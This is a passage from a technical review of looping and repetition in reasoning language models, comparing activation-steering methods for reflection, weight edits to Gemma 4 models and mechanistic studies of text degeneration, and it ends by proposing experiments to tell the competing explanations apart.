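STARS starts by looking for jumps at one chosen layer. It measures how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next, relative to its previous length:

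jump(t) = |h(t) − h(t − 1)| / |h(t − 1)|

A jump counts if it is far above the median for that layer. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the threshold is 1.509, so the change must be about one and a half times as long as the previous state. Lee and colleagues read 151 jumps and judged that 73% marked routine moves, such as starting a calculation, while 27% came with self-doubt or the beginning of a loop.

STARS then checks whether the jump reverses direction. It computes the cosine similarity between the latest change and the one before it, and calls the jump a flip if the result is below −0.2. At each flip, it compares the hidden state with those saved at earlier flips. If any similarity is above 0.9, it assumes the model has returned to an earlier state and adds text beginning "Wait. This line of thinking is looping." Otherwise, it treats the direction as new and adds a sentence asking the model to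 check whether that direction is valid.

On ConditionedMath, a set of familiar problems with an unusual condition added, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 54.6% with STARS, and its average output length fell from 9,825 tokens to 8,474. On AIME 2025, its accuracy rose from 39.3% to 43.3%. The change in output length on AIME 2025 is unclear, because one table gives 14,179 tokens with STARS and two others give 12,241, which is also the figure for AIME 2024. Qwen3-4B gained accuracy on both sets, but its outputs did not get shorter.

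Lee and colleagues report no loop rate, and their other experiments give reasons to doubt that STARS works by recognizing loops. They swapped its two sentences, inserting the one about looping when the model's direction was new and the one about a new direction when the model was looping. Accuracy on ConditionedMath was then 53.8%, two fewer correct attempts out of 260 than without the swap. Almost any prompt to reconsider seems to help on these problems. For Qwen3-4B, a fixed warning about the unusual condition at the start of the prompt raised accuracy from 56.5% to 67.7%, while STARS reached 58.8%.

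The recurrence test may also respond to repeated words. Lee and colleagues chose layer 2 for Qwen3-4B, where hidden states still depend heavily on the current token, so two uses of "Wait" might look like a return to the same state even in good reasoning. They also appear to have tuned the thresholds to the evaluation benchmarks. They say they calibrated the thresholds on separate problems, but they justify the final pair by its scores on ConditionedMath and AIME 2024. Of the nine pairs they tried with the 7-billion-parameter model, six scored lower on AIME 2024 than no intervention.

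The idea is still worth testing on real loops. In a verbatim loop, hidden states in successive cycles are nearly identical, so STARS should detect the recurrence easily if the repeated passage contains a flip, but it will never intervene if the passage contains none.

### Finding a direction for reflection

Steering methods target reflection, the steps in which a model checks its work, expresses doubt about it or starts over. They usually sort the steps of many traces into reflective and non-reflective ones, then subtract the average hidden state of the non-reflective steps from that of the reflective steps.

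SEAL, a 2025 method that several later papers use for comparison, sorts paragraphs into groups by keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively". According to *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), it takes the hidden state at the first token of each paragraph, computes the difference between the groups for each problem, and averages these differences across problems. During generation, it moves the hidden state away from reflection at each paragraph break.

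Keywords are an unreliable way to find the points where a model is about to reflect. Zhuang and colleagues took 541 places where a keyword had marked a reflective paragraph and had the model continue ten times from just before each one. In 54% of the places, none of the ten continuations contained reflection. Only 36 places led to reflection in at least eight of the ten. A direction built from all 541 is therefore mostly an average of places where the model could easily have done something else. Using only the 36 stable places raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42.6% to 49.6% under a tight limit of 1,024 tokens.

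#### Subtraction and projection in two dimensions

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and reflective states averaged (6, 3) while other states averaged (3, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is d = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product d·h measures how much of a state h lies along this direction. It is 6 for the average reflective state and 1 for the average of the other states.

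| Change to the state | Reflective state (6, 3) | Ordinary state (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 5d | (3, −1) | (0, −5) |
| Remove all of the part along d | (2.4, −1.8) | (2.4, −1.8) |
| Remove 30% of the part along d | (4.92, 1.56) | (2.82, −1.24) |
| Remove all of it, then restore the length | (5.37, −4.02) | (2.53, −1.90) |

Subtraction turns the reflective state into an ordinary one, but it moves the ordinary state just as far, to a point outside both groups. Projection, h − (d·h)d, removes only the state's component along d, so it changes the ordinary state much less. Restoring the original length then stretches the remaining components. The stretch is large in this example because most of the reflective state lay along d. It is usually smaller in a real model with thousands of dimensions, where one direction usually holds a small part of the state.

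#### Three ways to refine the recipe

CREST, introduced by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, works on individual attention heads. Zhang and colleagues train a probe on each head to separate reflective steps from others, then steer the roughly 38% of heads whose probes do this best. After each step, they remove the part of each chosen head's output that lies along its reflection vector and rescale the rest to the original length, so there is no steering strength to tune. Their vector is the average of the reflective states, without subtracting the average of the others, so it may also contain much that ordinary reasoning needs.

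Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, try to remove that shared part. They start from the difference of averages, keep only the part along the main directions in which the states vary, and then remove the component along the average of all the states. They steer only the layers that respond consistently when tested separately. At their chosen setting, the method removes 30% of the state's component along d at every token. Removing the shared part seems to protect accuracy. Without that step, the method saved twice as many tokens on GPQA-Diamond, but accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.2%. Replacing projection with a fixed shift made traces 28% longer.

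Manifold Steering, another method from 2025, projects the reflection direction onto a small subspace of the model's states to remove noise. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) considers SEAL the closest published method to Manifold Steering and tested SEAL instead, so the comparisons below omit Manifold Steering.

Vitenko's own method does not use labelled examples. It uses one trained model to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn words back into a hidden state. Vitenko took 35 points in one trace where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt, edited each description to predict that the solution would continue instead, and averaged the resulting changes in hidden state into one direction. VERS adds this direction at paragraph breaks.

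### What steering saves and costs

| Method | Tested by | Model and test | Tokens saved | Accuracy change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 17% | −0.4 |
| SEAL | Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 4% | −6.6 |
| SEAL | Vitenko | Qwen3-1.7B, 400 MATH problems | 19% | −1.8 |
| CREST | Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 34% | +0.8 |
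| CREST | Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 33% | 0.0 |
| CREST | Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH-500 | −8% (longer) | −0.3 |
| CREST | Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPQA-Diamond | 3% | −3.4 |
| Reflection Steering | Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH-500 | 22% | −0.1 |
| Reflection Steering | Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPQA-Diamond | 21% | −1.5 |
| Reflection Steering | Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 7% | −0.4 |
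| Reflection Steering | Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 10% | −1.5 |
| Reflection Steering | Hu and colleagues | QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 26% | −0.8 |
| Reflection Steering | Hu and colleagues | QwQ-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 16% | −2.1 |
| VERS | Vitenko | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 31% | −3.1 |
| VERS | Vitenko | Qwen3-1.7B, 128 competition problems | 14% | −7.0 |

Reflection Steering saves 16.9% on average over its six rows. The examples used to find its direction came from part of MATH-500, but the saving was slightly larger, at 23%, on the 350 problems not used for this. The result for QwQ-32B on MATH-500 deserves some caution, because the unsteered model scored only 75.6%, far below the 93.6% of the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

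Methods tend to perform best when their developers test them. Zhang and colleagues found that CREST cut token use by a third, while Hu and colleagues found that it made traces longer, although they used a different model. On AIME problems with Qwen3-30B, Zhang and colleagues also found that it saved only about 9%. SEAL made the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's traces 7% longer on AIME 2025.

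The token limit can change whether a method appears to raise or lower accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues found that SEAL raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 60.8% to 73.4%, but they stopped every trace at 4,096 tokens. With a limit of 32,768, Zhang and colleagues found that SEAL lowered the same model's score from 84.0% to 81.6%. Under the short limit, SEAL probably helped mainly by letting more traces finish, not by improving the model's reasoning. That still benefits anyone who has to work within 4,096 tokens.

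Simple instructions also work surprisingly well. Vitenko asked the model to solve the problem concisely and avoid repeating calculations. On the full GSM8K test, this saved 35% of tokens with almost no change in accuracy, while VERS saved 46% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On MATH-500, the instruction saved 24% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

#### Losing useful checks

Models sometimes need reflection to get the right answer. Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, gave two small models school maths problems, each with a deliberately flawed solution followed by one more word. With "Wait", Qwen2.5-3B got 36.0% right and Gemma3-4B 58.7%. With "Answer", which leaves no room for checking, they got 3.7% and 15.7%. These weren't reasoning models and they hadn't written the flawed solutions themselves, but a steering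 method that turns a "Wait" into a "Therefore" risks the same loss of accuracy whenever the earlier steps contain a mistake.

Harder problems contain more such mistakes. On MATH-500, VERS didn't lower the score at the easiest of the five levels, but lowered it by 8.2 points at the hardest. On competition problems, every method Vitenko tested scored below the unsteered model, and the drop from VERS didn't reliably shrink as models got larger. It was 7.0 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 5.6 at 235 billion.

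Most checks are still wasted. In 1,000 traces from Qwen3-1.7B, the model already had the right answer before 43% of its doubtful paragraphs, and in 97% of those cases the check changed nothing. But it is hard to know which checks to remove. Vitenko trained a probe that predicted useful checks fairly well (AUC 0.84), but the two selective versions of the method didn't improve the trade-off between accuracy and length.

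### Whether steering breaks loops

None of these papers shows that steering can end a loop. Zhuang and colleagues counted reflection words, which fell from 39 to 11 per trace. Vitenko counted paragraphs that begin with doubt. Either number can fall while the model keeps repeating a sentence that expresses no doubt, like the last line of the I-7 trace. SEAL, CREST and VERS act at paragraph breaks, so they would never intervene in that loop, which stays within one paragraph.

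Zhang and colleagues found that the few traces that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens were typically repetitive, and that they occurred both with and without CREST. They suggest supplementing CREST with a rule that ends repetitive traces early.

Hu and colleagues measured a loop rate, which they call collapse, but it was 0.0% before steering on all their main tests, so those tests could not show whether steering reduces looping. They also found that steering shortened long traces by a smaller proportion than short ones. If that also holds for models that loop, steering would remove the smallest proportion of tokens from the traces with the most wasted tokens.

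Steering might plausibly help with doom looping, because there the reflection itself is the failure. None of these papers tested this, and steering, like sampling settings, can't supply a fact the model never learned.

#### Steering hard enough to cause a loop

Steering meant to prevent loops can occasionally cause them. In Hu and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, Qwen3-30B-A3B never looped without steering. Its loop rate was still 0.0% when they removed 30% of the reflection component, but it rose to 0.2% at 70% and 1.1% at 100%. Traces also stopped getting shorter, averaging 3,292 tokens at 70% and 3,439 at 100%.

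Vitenko saw a much larger effect with Qwen3-235B-A22B. At a strength of 2, where the added vector is twice as long as the hidden state, 39% of outputs reached the token limit, which Vitenko attributes to loops. The recommended strength for that model was only slightly lower, at 1.5. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a different problem at its recommended strength, switching into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems.

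One possible reason is that models often leave a loop by writing "But" or "Wait", and steering makes those words less likely. A large enough push in any direction could also take the hidden state somewhere the later layers can't handle. To separate these explanations, researchers could count loops when steering with random vectors of the same magnitude. Vitenko steered the 1.7-billion-parameter model with random vectors, which made MATH-500 outputs 5–8% longer, but that comparison doesn't include loop counts.

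### Choosing a method and testing it

The choice of method should be based on a sample of traces that failed to finish under the developer's recommended sampling settings. If most of them end in verbatim repetition, the best option is to cut the trace and restart from an earlier point. A string-matching rule can trigger the cut, so the system doesn't need access to hidden states, but it must be able to make the model continue from edited text. A sensible approach is to cut the trace before the first repeat, add a short prompt, and give the model a small token budget to continue. If the model loops again, the system can ask for an immediate answer or pass the problem to a stronger model. Developers who can retrain the model may do better to train it not to loop.

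If the unfinished traces keep rewording the same idea, string matching won't catch them, and a probe or a second model has to detect the repetition. False positives will be common, so the intervention should be mild. Inserting a sentence is reasonable to try first because it deletes nothing. The test needs a control that inserts the same sentence at random points, since the STARS results suggest that the timing and wording may matter less than the interruption.

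Steering suits a different problem, traces that finish correctly but take too long. Asking the model to be concise is worth trying first. If that isn't enough, projection at a moderate strength has the better record on accuracy, and it is safest on easy problems. Vitenko rejects any strength that lowers accuracy on development problems by more than one point or more than doubles the share of outputs reaching the token limit. A stricter bound on that share makes sense if loops are a concern.

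Whichever method they use, developers should run the same problems with and without it and report four measures:

- **Loop rate:** the share of traces that loop, with the detection rule, including loops that begin after a restart or an inserted sentence.
- **Natural stopping:** the share of traces in which the model ends its own reasoning, without a forced answer or a token limit.
- **Accuracy:** the score on all problems, and separately on the hardest ones.
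- **Tokens:** everything the model generated, including text that the system later deleted.

Methods that shorten reasoning during generation can delete a substantial amount of text. Lee and colleagues found that ConCISE, which rewrites reflective steps as it goes, generated about 1.6 times as many tokens as its final traces contained.

It also helps to report these measures separately for traces that looped without the intervention and traces that didn't. The first group shows whether the method breaks loops, and the second shows how much it harms the other traces. Detecting a fall in the loop rate from 10% to 5%, with an 80% chance of success at the usual significance level, takes roughly 435 independent traces with the method and as many without it. The 30 problems in one year's AIME are too few for this.

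## Testing whether reasoning loops are the old text degeneration

Reasoning loops and text degeneration can both end with the model repeating the same words until it reaches the output limit. Duan and colleagues treat them as different failures, while Liquid AI treats them as the same one. If they share a mechanism, much of the research on ordinary language models also applies to reasoning models; otherwise, a fix for one may not work for the other.

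Every loop has an onset, when the model starts to repeat itself, and then persists for some time. Treating onset and persistence separately gives three hypotheses:

- **One mechanism:** The same process starts and sustains loops in ordinary and reasoning models. Reasoning models loop more only because they write longer texts with more restating in them.
- **Shared persistence:** Reasoning models start loops for reasons of their own, but once the text has repeated, the same copying process keeps the loop going in both kinds of model.
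- **Separate mechanisms:** Different parts of the model start and sustain the two kinds of loop.

### What each hypothesis predicts

"Copying components" in this table means induction heads and any neurons that promote repetition.

| Test | One mechanism | Shared persistence | Separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a base model the same problems | It loops as often, if its text is as long and as repetitive | It starts fewer loops, but continues a pasted loop just as readily | It starts fewer loops, and may soon leave a pasted one |
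| Lower the temperature | More loops in both | More loops in both | Probably more loops in both |
| Disable the copying components | Fewer loops start in both, and they end sooner | Loops end sooner in both, but the reasoning model still gets stuck | Only ordinary repetition improves |
| Use a probe trained on ordinary repetition | It recognizes reasoning loops and also predicts them | It recognizes them but can't predict them | It does neither |

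Temperature can't separate the hypotheses, because lowering it favours the most probable token whatever caused that token to lead.

The probe test is only slightly better. All verbatim loops contain repeated text, so a probe might recognize both kinds of loop by detecting repetition, even if different components sustain them. The result would be more informative if the probe failed to recognize reasoning loops, or if it predicted them before any wording had repeated. Duan and colleagues trained separate classifiers for numerical and statement loops, but nobody appears to have published a test of either classifier on the other kind of loop.

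Disabling the copying components is the best test because it changes the suspected cause directly.

### What researchers found in ordinary models

#### The decoding rule

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman and colleagues traced text degeneration to decoding methods that search for the most probable text, such as beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and chooses the most probable one overall. They concluded that maximizing probability is the wrong goal for open-ended writing. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, prevents many loops but doesn't explain why a model assigns such high probability to repeated text.

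#### Self-reinforcement

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied that question in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens. They repeated each sentence 100 times, fed the text to the model, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

When a sentence was repeated once, over 90% of its tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. Their probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. This effect, called self-reinforcement, occurred even with random tokens. It was stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with, so greedy decoding, which produces highly probable sentences, is particularly at risk.

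This experiment mainly measures persistence, because the researchers supplied the repeats. Most of the tokens they averaged also come from the middle of a sentence. For example, the model predicts "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love", when the second copy has already begun. Its prediction there is weak evidence of whether it would have started the second copy by itself.

Xu and colleagues also developed a treatment, DITTO, which trains the model on artificially repeated sentences. Its loss is lowest when each token's probability is λ times its probability in the previous copy. If λ is 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next. The training reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting normal text. Unlike Liquid AI's FTPO, which targets the onset of loops, DITTO targets their persistence.

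#### Induction heads

Induction heads, described earlier, are the obvious candidate for the copying behind self-reinforcement. To find them, researchers give the model a long sequence of tokens twice and measure how strongly each head attends to the token it should copy. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of N = 1,000 common tokens and this score:

I = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), where the sum runs over positions i from N + 1 to 2N − 1.

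Here a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. In the shorter sequence A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5 and the second B is at position 7. For that B, the formula uses the attention from position 7 to position 3, which holds the C that followed the first B. A head that always attended only to the right token would score 1.

A high score shows that a head attends in the right way, but not that the model depends on it. To test whether it does, researchers switch off the highest-scoring heads and compare the effect with switching off random ones. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that switching off the top 1% or 3% of induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B made it worse at recognizing repeated patterns in a prompt. Also switching off neurons linked to repetition reduced performance the most.

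#### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for "repetition neurons" in four pre-trained models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 1,000 texts that fell into repetition and measured how much each neuron's average activation increased from the 30 tokens before the second copy began to the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons, mainly in the middle layers and the last layer, had much larger increases than the rest. Those with the largest increases became more active as the repetition continued.

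Setting these neurons to zero from the start of the second copy reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem and do not determine what causes the rest.

They also raised the activation of the same neurons in texts that weren't repetitive. More of the texts became repetitive, although activating random neurons also caused many loops. In one example, the model finished its current sentence and then copied text from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying from earlier text, rather than making particular words more likely.

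Repetition neurons and induction heads were concentrated at some of the same depths in Gemma-2B, but their depths did not match closely in the Pythia and Llama models. Even ordinary models may therefore organize copying differently.

#### Repetition when a model runs out of facts

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied how repetition starts. They asked models to list 25 answers to questions that had no more than 15, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Once a model has given every correct answer it can produce, it has to stop, invent something or repeat itself.

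Ivgi and colleagues see repeating earlier answers and inventing new ones as fallbacks when a model lacks knowledge. Smaller models and those with less training tended to repeat, while larger and instruction-tuned models invented more. On questions about people who didn't exist, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Random sampling reduced repetition but led to more invented answers.

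Within a single output, the models tended to invent facts first, then reword earlier facts, and finally repeat text verbatim. This resembles the order in reasoning traces, where semantic loops come before verbatim ones. The Gemma 4 prompts that caused loops also asked for factual lists, so this is the closest link between the older work and the newer loops.

#### Two routes to the same repeated text

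Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether repetition has one cause in ordinary models. They cut off 16,000 sentences after 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue them with greedy decoding. The model began repeating itself in 82% of cases. They then made a second set of prompts, each containing two copies of a passage the model had repeated. Both sets led to the same repeated text, but the model had started the loop itself in the first set, while the researchers had started it in the second.

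The model was confident from the beginning in the loops it had started itself, but with the pasted copies its confidence started low and rose sharply after the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon compared the attention heads by translating each head's output into a prediction and checking whether it favoured the token that would continue the loop or the most probable token that would end it.

Two attention heads pushed the model towards continuing the loop, both when it had started the loop itself and when the copies had been pasted in. In the model's own loops, these heads became strongly active only once the text contained two copies. Other heads mattered in just one condition. Support for the model's own loops was spread across many heads, whereas support for pasted loops came from a few, and some others pushed against continuing.

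This matches the shared-persistence hypothesis on a small scale, since the shared heads became active only after some repetition. However, one of the heads specific to the model's own loops also stayed active in later cycles, so persistence wasn't entirely shared. Mahaut and Franzon measured what the heads contributed but didn't switch them off. The two conditions differed much less in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

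None of these findings about repetition comes from a reasoning model. The main evidence from reasoning models is the traces that Pipis et al. and Duan et al. analyzed, the LoopGuard tests that deleted repeated text, and the Gemma 4 weight edits.

### Editing the weights of Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues tried to stop loops by permanently changing a few parts of each Gemma 4 model. The models can answer with or without thinking, so the same weights produce both reasoning traces and ordinary answers. Their experiments provide the most detailed causal evidence so far about which components are involved in loops.

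#### How they ranked the neurons

They first recorded an output that looped, then zeroed the output of attention or the feed-forward network in one layer at a time and measured how much the probability of the loop's next token changed. This identified, for example, layer 36 of 60 in the 31-billion-parameter model and layer 18 of 42 in E4B.

They then scored every neuron n in the chosen layer:

score(n) = −Σ a(p) · ∂log P(t)/∂a(p), with the sum running over positions p in the text.

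Here a(p) is the neuron's activation at position p, and P(t) is the probability of the loop token t. The derivative measures how log P(t) responds to a small change in the activation. The score estimates how log P(t) would change if the neuron had no output, so a negative score means that the neuron supports the loop. For example, if a neuron matters at only one position, where its activation is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, its score is −0.6. Removing it should multiply the loop token's probability by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

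Lazaridis and colleagues used the scores only to pick candidate neurons. They then edited the highest-ranked ones, generated complete answers, and kept small edits that reduced looping without clearly lowering benchmark scores.

The 26-billion-parameter model needed a different method because it is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 128 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Lazaridis and colleagues looked for experts that the router selected much more often inside a loop, and they disabled three of them. The router had selected each of the three for less than 6% of tokens before the loop and more than 60% during it.

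#### How much looping fell

They chose the edits using eight prompts, then tested them with new random seeds on four reworded prompts and two new ones.

| Model | Edit | Loops on the original prompts (of 128) | Loops in the new test (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, another amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | Three neurons removed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons removed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
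| 26B | Three experts disabled | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

In the new test, loops fell from 46 to 12 of 384 outputs. All of them came from the four reworded prompts. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed for the small number of prompts, the estimated reduction was 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0. Each model's own interval included zero. The edits worked on these lists but may not work on other tasks.

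#### Comparison with random edits

Almost any change to a model might disturb a loop, so Lazaridis and colleagues also made five random edits to each model, changing the same layers and the same number of neurons or experts in the same way. The chosen edit led to fewer loops than any of the five random edits in E4B, in E2B without thinking, and in the 31-billion-parameter model with thinking. It did no better than some of the random edits in the 26-billion-parameter model or in E2B with thinking. The remaining setting had no loops to remove.

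Across all four models, the random edits left an average of about 33 loops in 384 outputs, compared with 46 before editing and 12 after the chosen edits. Part of the improvement may therefore come from any disturbance to the model, although the gap between 46 and 33 could be partly due to chance. Most of the reduction seems to depend on the choice of components.

#### The single-neuron edit

Reversing one neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops on the original prompts. In the new test, the edit prevented five loops but caused three new ones, so the total fell only from 6 to 4 of 96 outputs. The number of outputs that ended naturally dropped from 90 to 81. The small reduction in loops could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that a single neuron controls looping even in this model.

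Removing E2B's three strongest loop-supporting neurons in the same layer had already shown that other neurons could support loops in their place, since four of 128 outputs still looped, each on a different constellation name. The two-neuron edit prevented more loops than the single-neuron edit, but with thinking on, only 33 of 48 outputs ended naturally, compared with 44 before.

#### Unstable rankings

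If one set of neurons produced every loop, different loops should give similar neuron rankings. Lazaridis and colleagues recorded six loops each from E4B and the 31-billion-parameter model and ranked the neurons in the edited layer again for each loop. Even for loops from the same prompt, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged only 0.056 in E4B and 0.122 in the larger model. The lists of the top 100 neurons overlapped by about 10% and 21%, which is more than chance (about 1% in E4B) but far less than expected from a fixed loop circuit. The layer with the strongest effect also never matched the edited layer.

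The ranking method may explain some of this variation. It finds neurons that support one particular next token, but different loops repeat different words. In the 31-billion-parameter model, lists of *Firefly* episodes often got stuck on "The Message" and lists of *The Wire* episodes on "The Detail". With thinking on, removing only the neurons that ranked high on both prompts reduced the number of loops in 64 outputs from 13 to between 9 and 11. Removing each prompt's own top neurons left none. Some of these neurons may promote a particular episode title rather than repetition in general.

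#### Other models and what the edits show

Similar edits had some effect in other model families. In Qwen3.5-4B, reversing 100 neurons reduced the number of looping outputs, out of 400, from 181 to 104 by Liquid AI's detection rule and from 74 to 42 by Lazaridis and colleagues' rule. By Liquid AI's rule, the edit stopped 111 outputs from looping but made 34 others loop. In LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, looping fell from four of the nine outputs to one, but one of five random edits did just as well.

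E4B gives the best evidence that reasoning and ordinary answers can share a loop mechanism. In the new test, the same three-neuron edit reduced loops from 9 to 2 of 48 outputs with thinking on, and from 9 to 0 with thinking off. However, both modes use the same trained weights, so the test doesn't compare a base model with a reasoning model. The prompts also asked for the same kinds of list in both modes.

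The edits can't show whether the shared part is onset or persistence, because they are active from the first token. An edited model might leave loops sooner, or it might write something different earlier and never reach them. In E2B, the two stages may involve different layers, since layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect on the loop token during a loop, but the edits that best prevented loops were in layers 10 and 12.

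### Doom looping after the edits

Lazaridis and colleagues then gave the models 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, with thinking on, for the three prompts that caused the most trouble. E2B and E4B almost always finished, but the two larger models often didn't, and the edits changed how those two failed. Each row of the table counts outcomes in 48 outputs generated without a repetition penalty.

| Model | Tight or soft loop | Endless self-correction | Finished |
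|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, unedited | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, unedited | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

Loops that the detector could recognize fell from 43 to 22 across the two models, but endless self-correction rose from 23 to 55, and fewer outputs finished.

In one self-correcting output, the 31-billion-parameter model gave the title "The Detail" for an episode of *The Wire*, rejected it, wrote "I am looping", and started the list again. Writing that it was looping didn't help, because it still couldn't produce the correct title.

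This is consistent with Ivgi and colleagues' finding that a lack of knowledge can lead to repetition. Their models mostly repeated or invented answers, whereas the larger Gemma 4 models kept rejecting the answers they invented. Training a model to check its work may make such rejections more likely. The smaller Gemma models may finish because they write a wrong title and move on.

The edits also seem to have affected useful checking. When the unedited 31-billion-parameter model listed constellations, it often checked which letters had no names and then finished. At 4,000 tokens, it completed the list in five of eight attempts, but the edited model did so in only one. In the edited model's other attempts, the check disappeared and doom looping followed. Lazaridis and colleagues also tried disabling experts that were active during self-correction in the 26-billion-parameter model. This removed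 some late loops but caused new ones when the model listed Pokémon, which it had previously done without trouble. The model may need the parts that keep self-correction going to check its work.

A repetition penalty of 1.15 helped more outputs finish. With it, the edited 26-billion-parameter model finished 32 of 48 outputs and the unedited one finished 29, so most of the improvement came from the penalty rather than the edit. The edited 31-billion-parameter model still failed to finish more than half of its outputs.

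### Which hypothesis fits best

Shared persistence fits the evidence best, although nobody has shown that the same heads or neurons sustain both kinds of loop.

The strongest evidence that reasoning loops are the old text degeneration is that repeated text makes further repetition more likely in both ordinary and reasoning models. Xu and colleagues measured this in an ordinary model in 2022, and Pipis and colleagues saw the same rise in confidence in reasoning traces. In the LoopGuard tests, deleting the repeated text from the memory of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that can reason at length, ended nearly all of its loops. If the loops had depended on a faulty belief about the problem, more of them should have survived the deletion.

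Numerical loops best support the idea of a single mechanism, because all types of model produce them at similar rates and the task supplies the first repeated digits.

Lower temperatures increase looping in reasoning models, as they did in GPT-2. All three hypotheses allow for this, so it adds very little.

Statement loops are evidence against a single mechanism, because on LoopBench they are common in the open reasoning models and rare in the others. But base models can also repeat themselves often. With greedy decoding, Pythia-1.4B fell into repetition after 82% of Mahaut and Franzon's ordinary prompts, whereas the LoopBench results came from sampling with a repetition penalty. Base and instruction-tuned models may also write shorter solutions and never reach the point where a reasoning model gets stuck. LoopBench therefore shows that reasoning models have an extra way into statement loops,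 but not that a different mechanism keeps them there.

Duan and colleagues also found that semantic loops come before verbatim ones in reasoning models. This is weaker evidence of a new mechanism than it seems, because Ivgi and colleagues saw ordinary models reword earlier facts before repeating them exactly. The doubting and retrying in the semantic loops, which a reasoning model learns from its training traces, do seem to be new.

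After the edits, the larger models repeated themselves word for word less often but still made no progress. This doom looping is harder to explain with a single mechanism, because weakening that mechanism should have helped the models finish. We would expect this result if the edits weakened the copying but left the original obstacle in place. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the edits may also have damaged the models' ability to finish a check.

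Separate mechanisms remain possible. Ordinary models differ in how their repetition neurons relate to their induction heads, and the Gemma 4 rankings change from one loop to the next. Two models could both become more confident as text repeats but use different components. At present, "shared persistence" means only that the same kind of process seems to be at work, and researchers have not identified a shared circuit.

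On this reading, Liquid AI is probably right that the repetition itself is the old text degeneration, and Duan and colleagues are right that reasoning models can fall into it in new ways. Their claim that the repeated text acts as a logical premise isn't needed to explain why a verbatim loop continues, since random tokens also reinforce themselves when repeated.

### The experiment that would decide

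Researchers could settle much of this by disabling the same components in a base model and in a reasoning model trained from it. Qwen2.5-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B are a suitable pair because each layer and head in one has a counterpart in the other.

The experiment has to measure onset and persistence separately, because the overall looping rate depends on both and can't show which one changed. Suppose half of all traces start repeating, the model has a 3% chance of leaving the loop in each cycle, and the detector counts a loop only if it lasts 20 more cycles. About 54% of the loops last that long, so the measured looping rate is 27%. If a treatment halves the number of traces that start repeating, the rate falls to about 14%. It falls by almost as much if the treatment instead doubles the chance of leaving to 6%.

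The experiment could work as follows:

1. **Choose the components.** Find the induction heads with the repeated-token test and the repetition neurons with Hiraoka and Inui's method, using only the base model. Fix the list before looking at any reasoning loops, and check that the components still respond to repetition in the reasoning model.
2. **Measure onset.** Disable them from the start of each output. Count how often a first verbatim repeat begins per 1,000 tokens, and have human readers or a second model look for semantic loops.
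3. **Measure persistence.** Give both models the same texts, containing 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 copies of a passage. Disable the components only from the last copy onwards, and measure how often each model leaves the loop in the next cycle.
4. **Exchange the texts.** Use loops that each model wrote itself, and give them to the other model as well. This shows whether persistence depends on the text or on the model that wrote it.
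5. **Run the controls.** Disable the same number of random heads and neurons in the same layers, and test whether the models can still copy names and equations correctly.

The last control is essential because mathematics requires a lot of copying. A model that can no longer copy an equation from one line to the next may leave a loop and still fail to solve the problem, and it could also get stuck more often.

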